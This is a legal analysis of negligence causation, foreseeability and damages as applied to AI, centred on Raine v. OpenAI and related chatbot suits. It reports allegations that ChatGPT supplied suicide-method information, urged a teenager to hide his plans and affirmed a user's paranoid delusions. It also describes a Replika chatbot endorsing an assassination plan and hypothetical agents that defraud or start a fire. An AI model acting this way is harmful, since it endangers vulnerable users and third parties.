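The but-for test gives an absurd result when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If two careless campers start separate fires that merge and burn down a cabin, each can say that the other fire would have destroyed it anyway. American courts avoid this result by asking whether each camper's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. California adopted that wording for negligence cases generally in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). Under the state's standard jury instruction, however, conduct is still not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, except in cases like the two fires.

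Sometimes the plaintiff cannot tell whose carelessness did the damage. In *Fairchild* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and no one could show scientifically which exposure had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held each employer liable for materially increasing the risk. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken in pregnancy. Some 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares.

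AI could produce the same problem. A company that runs a model on its own servers can record who uses it and for what. If it instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives companies a perverse incentive to choose the riskier kind of release. *Sindell* would be a poor remedy. Market share was a fair guide to each company's share of the harm from DES because one maker's DES was much like another's, but the most popular AI model may be useless for hacking.

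### Raine v. OpenAI

In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects the negligence claims against OpenAI to depend on causation. The best-known example is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and killed himself in April 2025. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* sets out his parents' allegations, which no court has yet tested at trial.

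ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, the parents allege, OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction never to "change or quit the conversation", and in February 2025 it removed suicide from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. ChatGPT allegedly gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find evidence of his plans and stop him, it urged him to keep the evidence hidden. OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

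OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer to the lawsuit, the company said the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal (2025). It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he used it and that people had ignored his cries for help. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to find fault in everyone else.

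The but-for test removes only the careless part of what the defendant did, so a jury weighing these arguments should usually compare the real events with a world that still has chatbots. If OpenAI was careless to drop the refusal rule, the jury should imagine Adam using a ChatGPT that still had it. If the carelessness was a rushed launch, the jury should imagine him using whatever OpenAI would have released after proper testing, which might have been much the same. Weil argues that nobody can trace through an opaque model how more testing would have changed one conversation, and thinks this is a strong reason to prefer strict liability.

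The refusal rule is easier to assess. If OpenAI has kept the earlier version, experts could feed Adam's messages into it and see how it replies, though no experiment can show what Adam would have done next. He might have found the same information with a search engine, which is a serious objection to any claim based only on facts about methods. But people do not always look for another method when one is blocked, and public-health researchers have repeatedly found that suicides can fall overall when a common means becomes harder to obtain. A web page would also not have talked to him for hours a day or urged him to hide his plans. The parents' case is strongest on the allegation that the chatbot urged him to hide his plans, because his family might otherwise have found out in time.

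The 100 referrals suggest that one more would have made no difference. This helps OpenAI less than it seems to, because the parents complain that OpenAI did not end the conversations, although they say it did so when users requested copyrighted material.

Adam's history is harder to assess, because a defendant must take an unusually fragile victim as it finds him. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten metal burned a worker's lip, and cancer developed at the burn because the tissue was already premalignant. His employer was liable for his death, although most people would have suffered only a burn. By the same reasoning, OpenAI cannot escape liability by showing that a happier teenager would have been unharmed by the same conversations. It can still use Adam's history as evidence that he would have died even if ChatGPT had responded well.

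Courts can make causation easier for the plaintiff to prove. In many failure-to-warn cases, American judges presume that people would have heeded a proper warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital gave her twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, the court may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan relies on such rulings in his reply to Weil.

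The inference is weaker for suicide than for a rare lung disease, because suicide has many causes and ChatGPT has a vast number of users. The parents' complaint quotes an estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that about 1,500 people a week who had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT killed themselves. Many of them would presumably have died whatever the chatbot wrote. To prove causation, the parents will need the details of Adam's conversations as well as evidence of the general risk.

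### The coordinated California cases

*Raine* is now part of a coordinated California proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy brought 12 suits together on 3 February and paused them until a coordination trial judge was assigned. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* describes eight of the suits, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. One judge can deal efficiently with what OpenAI knew and changed, but the plaintiffs will still have to prove causation for each person harmed.

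The evidence varies widely in the newer cases. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expected to join the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who, it says, had no history of mental health problems. Police found no family or emotional cause for his death. OpenAI may have no earlier risk factors to cite, but the family still has to show that philosophical conversations led a healthy boy to kill himself. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports his father's statement that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, which is evidence of what the conversations covered but not of their effect on him.

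As of early December 2026, the coordinated cases appear to have no public trial date or ruling on causation. A federal court could reach the issue first. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

### Several companies, one injury

OpenAI both made and ran the chatbot that Adam used, but the developer and the operator are often different companies. For example, one company might train a model, a second might retrain it on medical data, and a clinic might offer it to patients as a chatbot without checking its answers. The chatbot then tells a patient to take a dangerous dose. If the developer carelessly left out a safeguard that the retraining would have destroyed anyway, the omission made no difference, just as the doctor's mistake made none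 in *Barnett*. But if a filter at any of the three stages would have blocked the answer, all three companies caused the injury. An expert may have to run the model with and without each company's changes to find out which happened, and the patient will rarely have the access needed for that.

A jury that holds all three liable then divides the responsibility, say 20% to the developer, 50% to the retraining company and 30% to the clinic. Suppose the patient has lost $4 million in earnings and medical costs and the jury awards another $6 million for pain. In California, she can collect the whole $4 million from any of the three, but each owes only its own share of the $6 million. If the retraining company is bankrupt, she therefore gets $7 million instead of $10 million. In England, she could usually collect everything from any one of them, which could then seek contributions from the others.

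Ramakrishnan would extend liability to outside testers, data suppliers and cloud providers whose failures were serious enough. For many of them he would require gross negligence or recklessness, and he would consider exempting non-profit safety testers.

### Harm that does not count

A plaintiff must prove damage as well as carelessness, and not every physical change counts as damage. In *Rothwell* (2007), workers whose employers had carelessly exposed them to asbestos had developed small, symptomless patches of scarring around the lungs. The House of Lords held that neither the patches nor the workers' anxiety about future disease counted as damage. Someone who receives lethal advice from a chatbot and ignores it would normally have no claim either.

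Physical injury and property damage count, but financial loss without either, which lawyers call pure economic loss, usually does not. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor's workers cut the power to a factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It could not recover the £1,767 it lost from being unable to melt more metal until the power returned. American courts also restrict claims for emotional harm alone, mainly to people who were themselves in physical danger or who saw a close relative killed. Formally, these are limits on duty, so a judge can dismiss the claim at the outset.

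Ramakrishnan argues that these limits will leave "remedial black holes" when AI models behave badly. If a user tells a model to keep an online business profitable, and it does so by defrauding a stranger, the stranger has suffered pure economic loss. If a chatbot talks to a child in a sexualised way and causes severe distress, the child has no physical injury. In both cases the developer may owe nothing in negligence even if it was careless.

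He does not want courts to abolish the limits. A general duty to avoid emotional distress could make a company liable for retiring a model its users loved. Some users grieved, for example, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. A general duty not to enable fraud could make a programming teacher liable for a pupil who turned to crime. He proposes a narrower duty: developers should take reasonable care not to release models that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. He argues that developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour, and that they made the agent that misbehaves. He also cites a 2023 case where New York's highest court allowed a fraud victim to sue a bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible.

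The proposal seems right for deliberate deception, but it would leave a large gap. Fraud requires a false statement by someone who knows it is false or does not care whether it is true. That would not cover a model that states a false tax rule by mistake, even if someone loses their savings as a result. The victim may have a stronger claim against the business that deployed the model. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 after its website chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares. The airline owed its customer a duty of care, but a developer with no connection to the customer might not.

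### What the defendant pays

Damages are meant to put the plaintiff in the position she would have been in without the tort, as far as money can. They cover medical costs, lost earnings and care, plus an inevitably somewhat arbitrary amount for pain. After a death, American law usually allows a claim for the family's losses and another for what the victim suffered before dying, and the Raines bring both. English law is much less generous to bereaved parents, who receive a fixed sum, set at £15,120 in 2020, plus any financial losses they can prove.

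Courts reduce damages for the plaintiff's own fault. If a Californian suffers $1 million in losses and is 30% to blame, she gets $700,000. In many other states she would get nothing if she was more than half to blame, and in a few, any fault can defeat the claim. OpenAI says that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, and that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A jury would have to judge his conduct by the standard of a 16-year-old, and it may give little weight to terms of use that ChatGPT allegedly did not enforce. Whether his decision to kill himself relieves OpenAI of liability altogether is a question of proximate cause.

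US juries can add punitive damages if the defendant knowingly disregarded a serious risk. Ordinary carelessness is not enough, and California requires clear and convincing evidence. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. The Raines seek punitive damages, and their best allegation in support is that OpenAI deliberately removed a safeguard. English courts almost never award punitive damages for negligence.

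None of this helps much if the harm is larger than the company can pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and leave a 1% chance of disaster. Advanced measures cost $50 million and leave a 0.5% chance, and comprehensive ones cost $200 million and leave a 0.1% chance. The comprehensive measures are worth having, because they cost $190 million more than the basic ones and reduce the expected damage by $1.8 billion. But the company cannot lose more than its $5 billion, so a 1% chance of disaster costs it only $50 million on average.

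These figures weaken his argument that negligence, unlike strict liability, still rewards such a company for taking care. A company concerned only with its own money would not spend another $190 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. It might pay an extra $40 million for the advanced measures if it expected jurors to accept them as reasonable. Under Hand's formula, jurors should not accept them, because another $150 million would prevent $800 million of expected damage. If the disaster happened, the victims would recover at most 2.5% of their losses, and punitive damages would add nothing.

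Families suing over a suicide will probably find factual causation harder to prove than breach, because it depends on how one person would have responded to a conversation that never took place. Causation should be easier to prove when an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, since logs may record exactly what it did. Damage is easy to prove after a death, but someone defrauded by a model may prove the full loss and still have no negligence claim against the developer, unless courts change the law.

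## Foreseeability and intervening acts

Factual causation rules out very little, because a careless act can have effects for years. Some of those effects are so odd or distant that few people would make the defendant pay for them. Courts limit liability mainly by foreseeability, which means what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected. They may consider foreseeability three times in one case, each time to answer a different question.

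To adapt an example from Cardi's *Purging Foreseeability* (2005), suppose a driver stops at the side of a road to watch the sunset, and a passing car hits his and injures his passenger. At the duty stage, the judge asks whether careless parking could harm people like the passenger, and it obviously could. At the breach stage, the jury asks whether the risk was large enough to guard against. The risk was large enough on the Long Island Expressway at rush hour, but it may not have been on an empty country road. At the proximate cause stage, the jury asks whether this was the kind of harm that made stopping there careless, and a collision is that kind of harm. If a rotten tree had fallen on the parked car instead, the driver would probably owe nothing, because only the traffic made it careless to stop.

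Breach depends on the whole range of harm that the defendant's conduct might have caused, while proximate cause depends on the harm that actually happened. Cardi imagines two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally careless because they exposed other people to the same dangers.

### Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad

In August 1924 Helen Palsgraf was standing on a station platform in Brooklyn when a man carrying a small parcel wrapped in newspaper jumped onto a departing train. One guard reached out to help him in, a second pushed him from behind, and the parcel fell on the rails. It contained fireworks, which exploded. The shock knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform, and they hit Palsgraf. A jury found for her, but New York's highest court dismissed her claim by four votes to three in *Palsgraf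 v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928).

Chief Judge Cardozo, who had written *MacPherson*, decided the case on duty. He wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed." The guards may have been careless towards the man and his parcel, but Palsgraf had to show a wrong to herself, and nothing about the parcel suggested danger to somebody standing so far away.

Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty to the world at large. A driver who speeds down Broadway is negligent whether he hits another car or misses it by an inch, and anyone he hurts can sue, within the limits of proximate cause. Andrews said that judges set those limits by declining to trace events past some point, for reasons of convenience, public policy and "a rough sense of justice". He called this "practical politics". In one of his examples, a chauffeur carelessly hits a car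 that, unknown to him, is full of dynamite, and the explosion startles a nursemaid ten blocks away, who drops a baby. Andrews agreed that the baby should recover nothing, but only because the injury was too remote.

The disagreement matters because on Cardozo's view a judge can end the case by finding no duty, while on Andrews's view the case will usually go to a jury. Prosser's *Palsgraf Revisited* (1953) counted thirteen judges who considered the case at its various stages. Seven sided with Palsgraf, at least in leaving the question to the jury, but four of the other six sat on the court that made the final decision.

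Courts in most states still consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. According to Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), Cardi's survey of every American jurisdiction, *The Hidden Legacy of Palsgraf* (2011), found it "nearly ubiquitous" at that stage. Courts were split fairly evenly over whether the test was foreseeability of the harm, of harm to this plaintiff, of the risk, or just foreseeability in general. The Restatement (Third) moves the question of foreseeability from the judge to the jury. *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* (Steenson, 2023) lists Arizona, Iowa, Nebraska and New Mexico among the states that have done the same, and Delaware, Indiana and Kansas as states that refused. Abungu also counts Kentucky as having dropped foreseeability from duty, but Steenson treats Kentucky as unsettled.

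### The kind of harm

English judges argued over a similar problem under the heading of remoteness. In *Re Polemis* (1921), dockers unloading a ship dropped a plank into the hold. It struck a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the ship burned out. Nobody could have expected the spark, but a falling plank could obviously have damaged something. The Court of Appeal held that this was enough to make those responsible for a careless act liable for all its direct consequences. Andrews cited the decision with approval in *Palsgraf*.

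The rule in *Re Polemis* lasted forty years, until *The Wagon Mound* (1961). A ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour, and it drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Two days later, molten metal ignited floating cotton waste, which set fire to the oil, and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water, although it would plainly foul the wharf. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard Australian appeals, refused to follow *Re Polemis* and held that the defendants were liable only for a kind of damage they could have foreseen, so they did not have to pay for the fire.

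Five years later, the owners of two ships damaged in the same fire sued and won. Their evidence persuaded the Privy Council that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small risk of fire. The wharf's owner had good reason not to argue this in the earlier case. If the engineer should have foreseen a fire, perhaps the wharf manager who let the welding continue should have too, and at that time any fault on the wharf owner's side would have defeated its claim.

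Under *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact way it happens need not be. Workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked one of the lamps into the hole, the paraffin vapour exploded, and he fell in and was badly burned. The explosion was unforeseeable, but a child playing with a paraffin lamp might easily burn himself, and the House of Lords held that it did not matter how the burns came about. The extent of the harm need not be foreseeable either, so the employer in *Smith v Leech Brain* had to pay damages for a cancer that began with a burn on the lip.

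Most American courts apply much the same test, asking whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk that made the defendant's conduct careless.

### How the description decides the answer

The test depends on what counts as a "kind" of harm. In *Doughty v Turner*, decided a year after *Hughes*, a factory worker was burned when a vat of molten chemicals erupted. Somebody had let the vat's cover slip in, which set off a reaction that nobody knew about. A splash was foreseeable and would also have burned him, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, and he lost. The decision is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, where the exploding lamp counted as just another way of getting burned.

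AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, will lead to many arguments like this. Abungu imagines an agent that controls a home's appliances and switches on the electric stove while the resident is asleep. Something flammable nearby catches fire, and the resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation.

The resident's lawyer would say that an agent controlling appliances caused a fire. Anyone who connects software to a stove should expect that this might happen. The developer's lawyer would describe each step. Suppose the resident had told the agent to keep the house above 18 degrees. The boiler failed at two in the morning, so the agent looked for another heat source among the devices it controlled and turned on a stove ring that had a tea towel lying on it. Probably nobody at the company had imagined this. Both descriptions are accurate, but the fire is foreseeable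 only under the first.

*Hughes* would help the resident, because burns are burns however the agent came to cause them. The developer would cite *Doughty*.

*Foreseeability Conventions* (Witt and Savige, 2023) argues that no description of an accident is the correct one, and that courts manage by using conventions they have gradually adopted about which description to use. In its main example, ice tore a badly moored grain ship loose on the Buffalo River in January 1959. The ship struck a second one, whose keeper had gone to watch television. Both ships then hit a drawbridge, whose operator had left early for a tavern, and the wreckage dammed the river and flooded factories for three miles upstream. Nobody could have predicted all of that, but Judge Henry Friendly asked only whether people with property on the river were foreseeable victims of a loose ship, and they were. He would have refused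 a claim by a patient whose doctor could no longer cross the bridge, and another panel of the court later refused one by the owners of stranded grain. In both situations, the judges relied on flat rules without having to decide what was foreseeable.

Courts have no such conventions for AI agents yet. The first judges to hear these cases will have to choose how general a description to use, and their choice may decide who wins.

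Courts have tended to treat more kinds of harm as foreseeable as industry has grown. In 1866 New York's highest court held that a railroad that carelessly started a fire need not have expected it to spread to a second building. Witt and Savige attribute the change partly to scale and insurance, since a company with millions of customers can predict accidents that would surprise a single household. AI developers have customers on that scale, and many can search their own records for early cases of a problem.

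### When somebody else acts in between

An intervening act is an act by the plaintiff or a third person that follows the defendant's carelessness and contributes to the harm. It can end the defendant's responsibility, but usually doesn't if it was foreseeable. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief stole some jewellery. The decorator had to pay for the loss because the point of his duty to lock the door was to keep thieves out.

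American courts were once more willing to excuse a defendant when a third party intended harm. In a 1910 Kentucky case, a man struck a match after a railway's tank car spilled gasoline in a street. The court held that the railway could be liable if he was lighting a cigar, but not if he meant to start a fire. Modern courts are more likely to ask whether the crime was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Dorsey v. Reider* (2014), which Steenson describes, three drunk men were arguing outside a Florida bar. Reider blocked Dorsey's way out while Reider's friend fetched a tomahawk from Reider's truck and attacked Dorsey with it. An appeal court found no duty because nothing showed that Reider knew about the tomahawk. The Florida Supreme Court disagreed because blocking the exit from an escalating fight had created a foreseeable zone of risk. The plaintiffs in the Florida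 State University litigation may want to cite this case, though OpenAI can respond that, unlike Reider, it did not block anyone's escape.

Suicide can also be an intervening act, and OpenAI may rely on this in *Raine*. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a careless defendant is liable for a suicide if the victim could not control the impulse, but not if he understood what he was doing and could have stopped himself. The reasoning in *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999) would help the Raines more. Police in London had left the hatch of a cell door open, and a prisoner they knew to be a suicide risk hanged himself from it. The House of Lords held that his suicide did not excuse the police, even if he was sane, because it was exactly what they had a duty to prevent. It halved the damages because he was partly responsible. Unlike the prisoner, however, Adam Raine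 was never in the defendant's custody.

The suits over the deaths of Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg raise both problems. In December 2025, First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in California state court, and Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, Lyons alleges that over hundreds of hours ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was not crazy, that he had computer chips implanted in him, and that enemies, including people he knew, were trying to assassinate him. She alleges that it eventually convinced him that Adams, his mother, wanted to kill him. He then killed her and himself.

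If it was careless to release a model that confirmed paranoid beliefs, a user's attack on a supposed enemy looks like the theft in *Stansbie*. OpenAI can answer that most people with delusions never attack anyone, and that a reasonable developer would have thought of suicide long before murder. On that argument, foreseeability is easier for Lyons to prove, although her side represents the killer.

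In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because the state case covered the same ground. He refused in April, partly because what OpenAI knew about the risk of Soelberg harming himself might differ from what it knew about the risk to Adams. His ruling only allowed the case to continue, and did not decide whether either death was foreseeable or whether OpenAI remained responsible despite Soelberg's acts.

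An English criminal case may help both estates. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the prosecution of Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill man who told a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he meant to assassinate the Queen. It answered, "That's very wise." He scaled a palace wall with a crossbow, and the judge who sentenced him in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason. The following year, OpenAI released the model that Soelberg used. After *Chail*, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen a chatbot encouraging a deluded user to attack someone.

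### California's AB 316

The developer of an autonomous agent might try to blame the agent itself, as if it were a third person who had intervened. California has barred this defence since 1 January 2026, when AB 316 took effect as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

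The section expressly preserves other defences, so a defendant can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault. The developer in the stove example therefore could not deny responsibility on the ground that the agent did it, but it could use much the same evidence to argue that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent to heat a house with a stove.

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls the law, which she wrote, "a simple but powerful guardrail". However, supporters at the University of San Diego (2025) told the governor that it merely clarified what even the bill's opponents agreed the law should be. This seems right, because an intervening act is normally something a person does or a natural event such as a storm, and courts do not usually excuse manufacturers because their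 machines behaved unexpectedly. The law also does not address human intervening acts, so OpenAI can still blame Soelberg.

### Should courts relax the test for AI?

Some scholars think that foreseeability gives developers too much protection even without the defence that AB 316 bars. If nobody can predict what a learning system will do, they argue, nobody may be at fault when it hurts someone. Abungu argues that developers chose this unpredictability. They could have used decision trees or other systems that people can follow step by step, but they chose large neural networks because these perform better. They also gave their agents goals without specifying how to handle every situation. In Abungu's view, a company should not escape liability because of opacity that it chose.

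This overstates the choice that developers had. A decision tree cannot run a household from spoken requests, so many products could not have been built without an opaque system. A more modest version of the argument is stronger. A developer that knows it cannot predict its agent's behaviour can foresee that the agent will sometimes act in ways nobody predicted, and can limit what the agent controls. For example, the developer could have left the stove off the agent's list of devices without any new technology.

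Abungu proposes that judges deciding whether a duty exists should treat any personal injury from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of an autonomous agent as foreseeable. (Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.) In states such as New York, he says, judges look closely at the facts before they find a duty. In his example, a hospital agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. At present the developer might win before trial by arguing that nobody could have anticipated how the agent's planning would interact with the hospital's data. Under the proposal, the patient's estate would establish a duty without showing that this particular error was predictable. The developer could still argue at the breach and proximate cause stages that it had taken care and could not have foreseen the death.

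Weil would relax the test at the proximate cause stage instead. According to Abungu, Weil wants courts to hold a developer liable if it should have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was unexpected. Maarten Herbosch, another legal scholar, also thinks a foreseeable category of harm should be enough. He thinks negligence law needs adjusting more than replacing.

Any harm is foreseeable if it is described generally enough. The Indiana Supreme Court made this point in *Goodwin v. Yeakle's Sports Bar* (2016), where a customer had shot people in a bar. The court said that in the broadest sense "all crimes anywhere are 'foreseeable'", and that imposing a duty on that basis would make bar owners insurers of their customers' safety. It held that the shooting was unforeseeable as a matter of law.

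The objection does limited damage to Abungu's proposal, because a plaintiff who establishes a duty must still prove the other elements of negligence. His category covers almost every way in which an agent could injure someone, so it amounts to a rule that developers always owe a duty for personal injury. He could state that rule directly, as the Restatement more or less does. The objection is more serious for Weil. Proximate cause is usually the last limit on liability, and a very general description of the harm at that stage would leave little to protect a careless developer from liability for freak accidents. *Hughes* suggests a reasonable middle course, in which courts describe the injury and its immediate source, such as burns from a stove, and ignore the steps by which the agent caused it.

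Hindsight is hard to correct for. Jurors must judge what the developer could have foreseen before the accident, but they already know that it happened. Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) tested the effect of such knowledge. Some volunteers considered whether a city should take further precautions against a possible flood, and three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify them. Other volunteers heard parallel evidence in a trial after a flood, and a majority found the city negligent for not taking the precautions. An attempt to correct the bias made no significant difference.

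Sending more cases to juries, as Abungu proposes, would expose more developers to this bias. He mentions that courts try to avoid hindsight but does not explain how jurors could. The best protection is probably evidence from before the accident, such as test results, users' complaints and reports of similar failures. This evidence can help either side. A developer can use it to counter hindsight bias if it looked hard for the problem and found nothing, but not if it never looked.

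Cardi predicted that removing foreseeability from duty would alter few results, because judges could still end weak cases by ruling that no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. It would also change less in California and Florida, where many of the current suits are, because those states already define duty broadly.

Foreseeability should not be very hard to prove when a chatbot contributes to a user's suicide, because developers have written about that risk and trained their models to respond to it. It will be harder to prove when a user kills someone else, and perhaps hardest when an agent injures someone in a way that nobody has seen before. In that last case, the developer can honestly say that the specific accident surprised it, even if the plaintiff honestly believes that something of the kind was bound to happen. More evidence will not settle this disagreement, because it is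 about how specifically to describe the accident. Until appeal courts decide how specific the description should be in AI cases, similar cases may well be decided differently.
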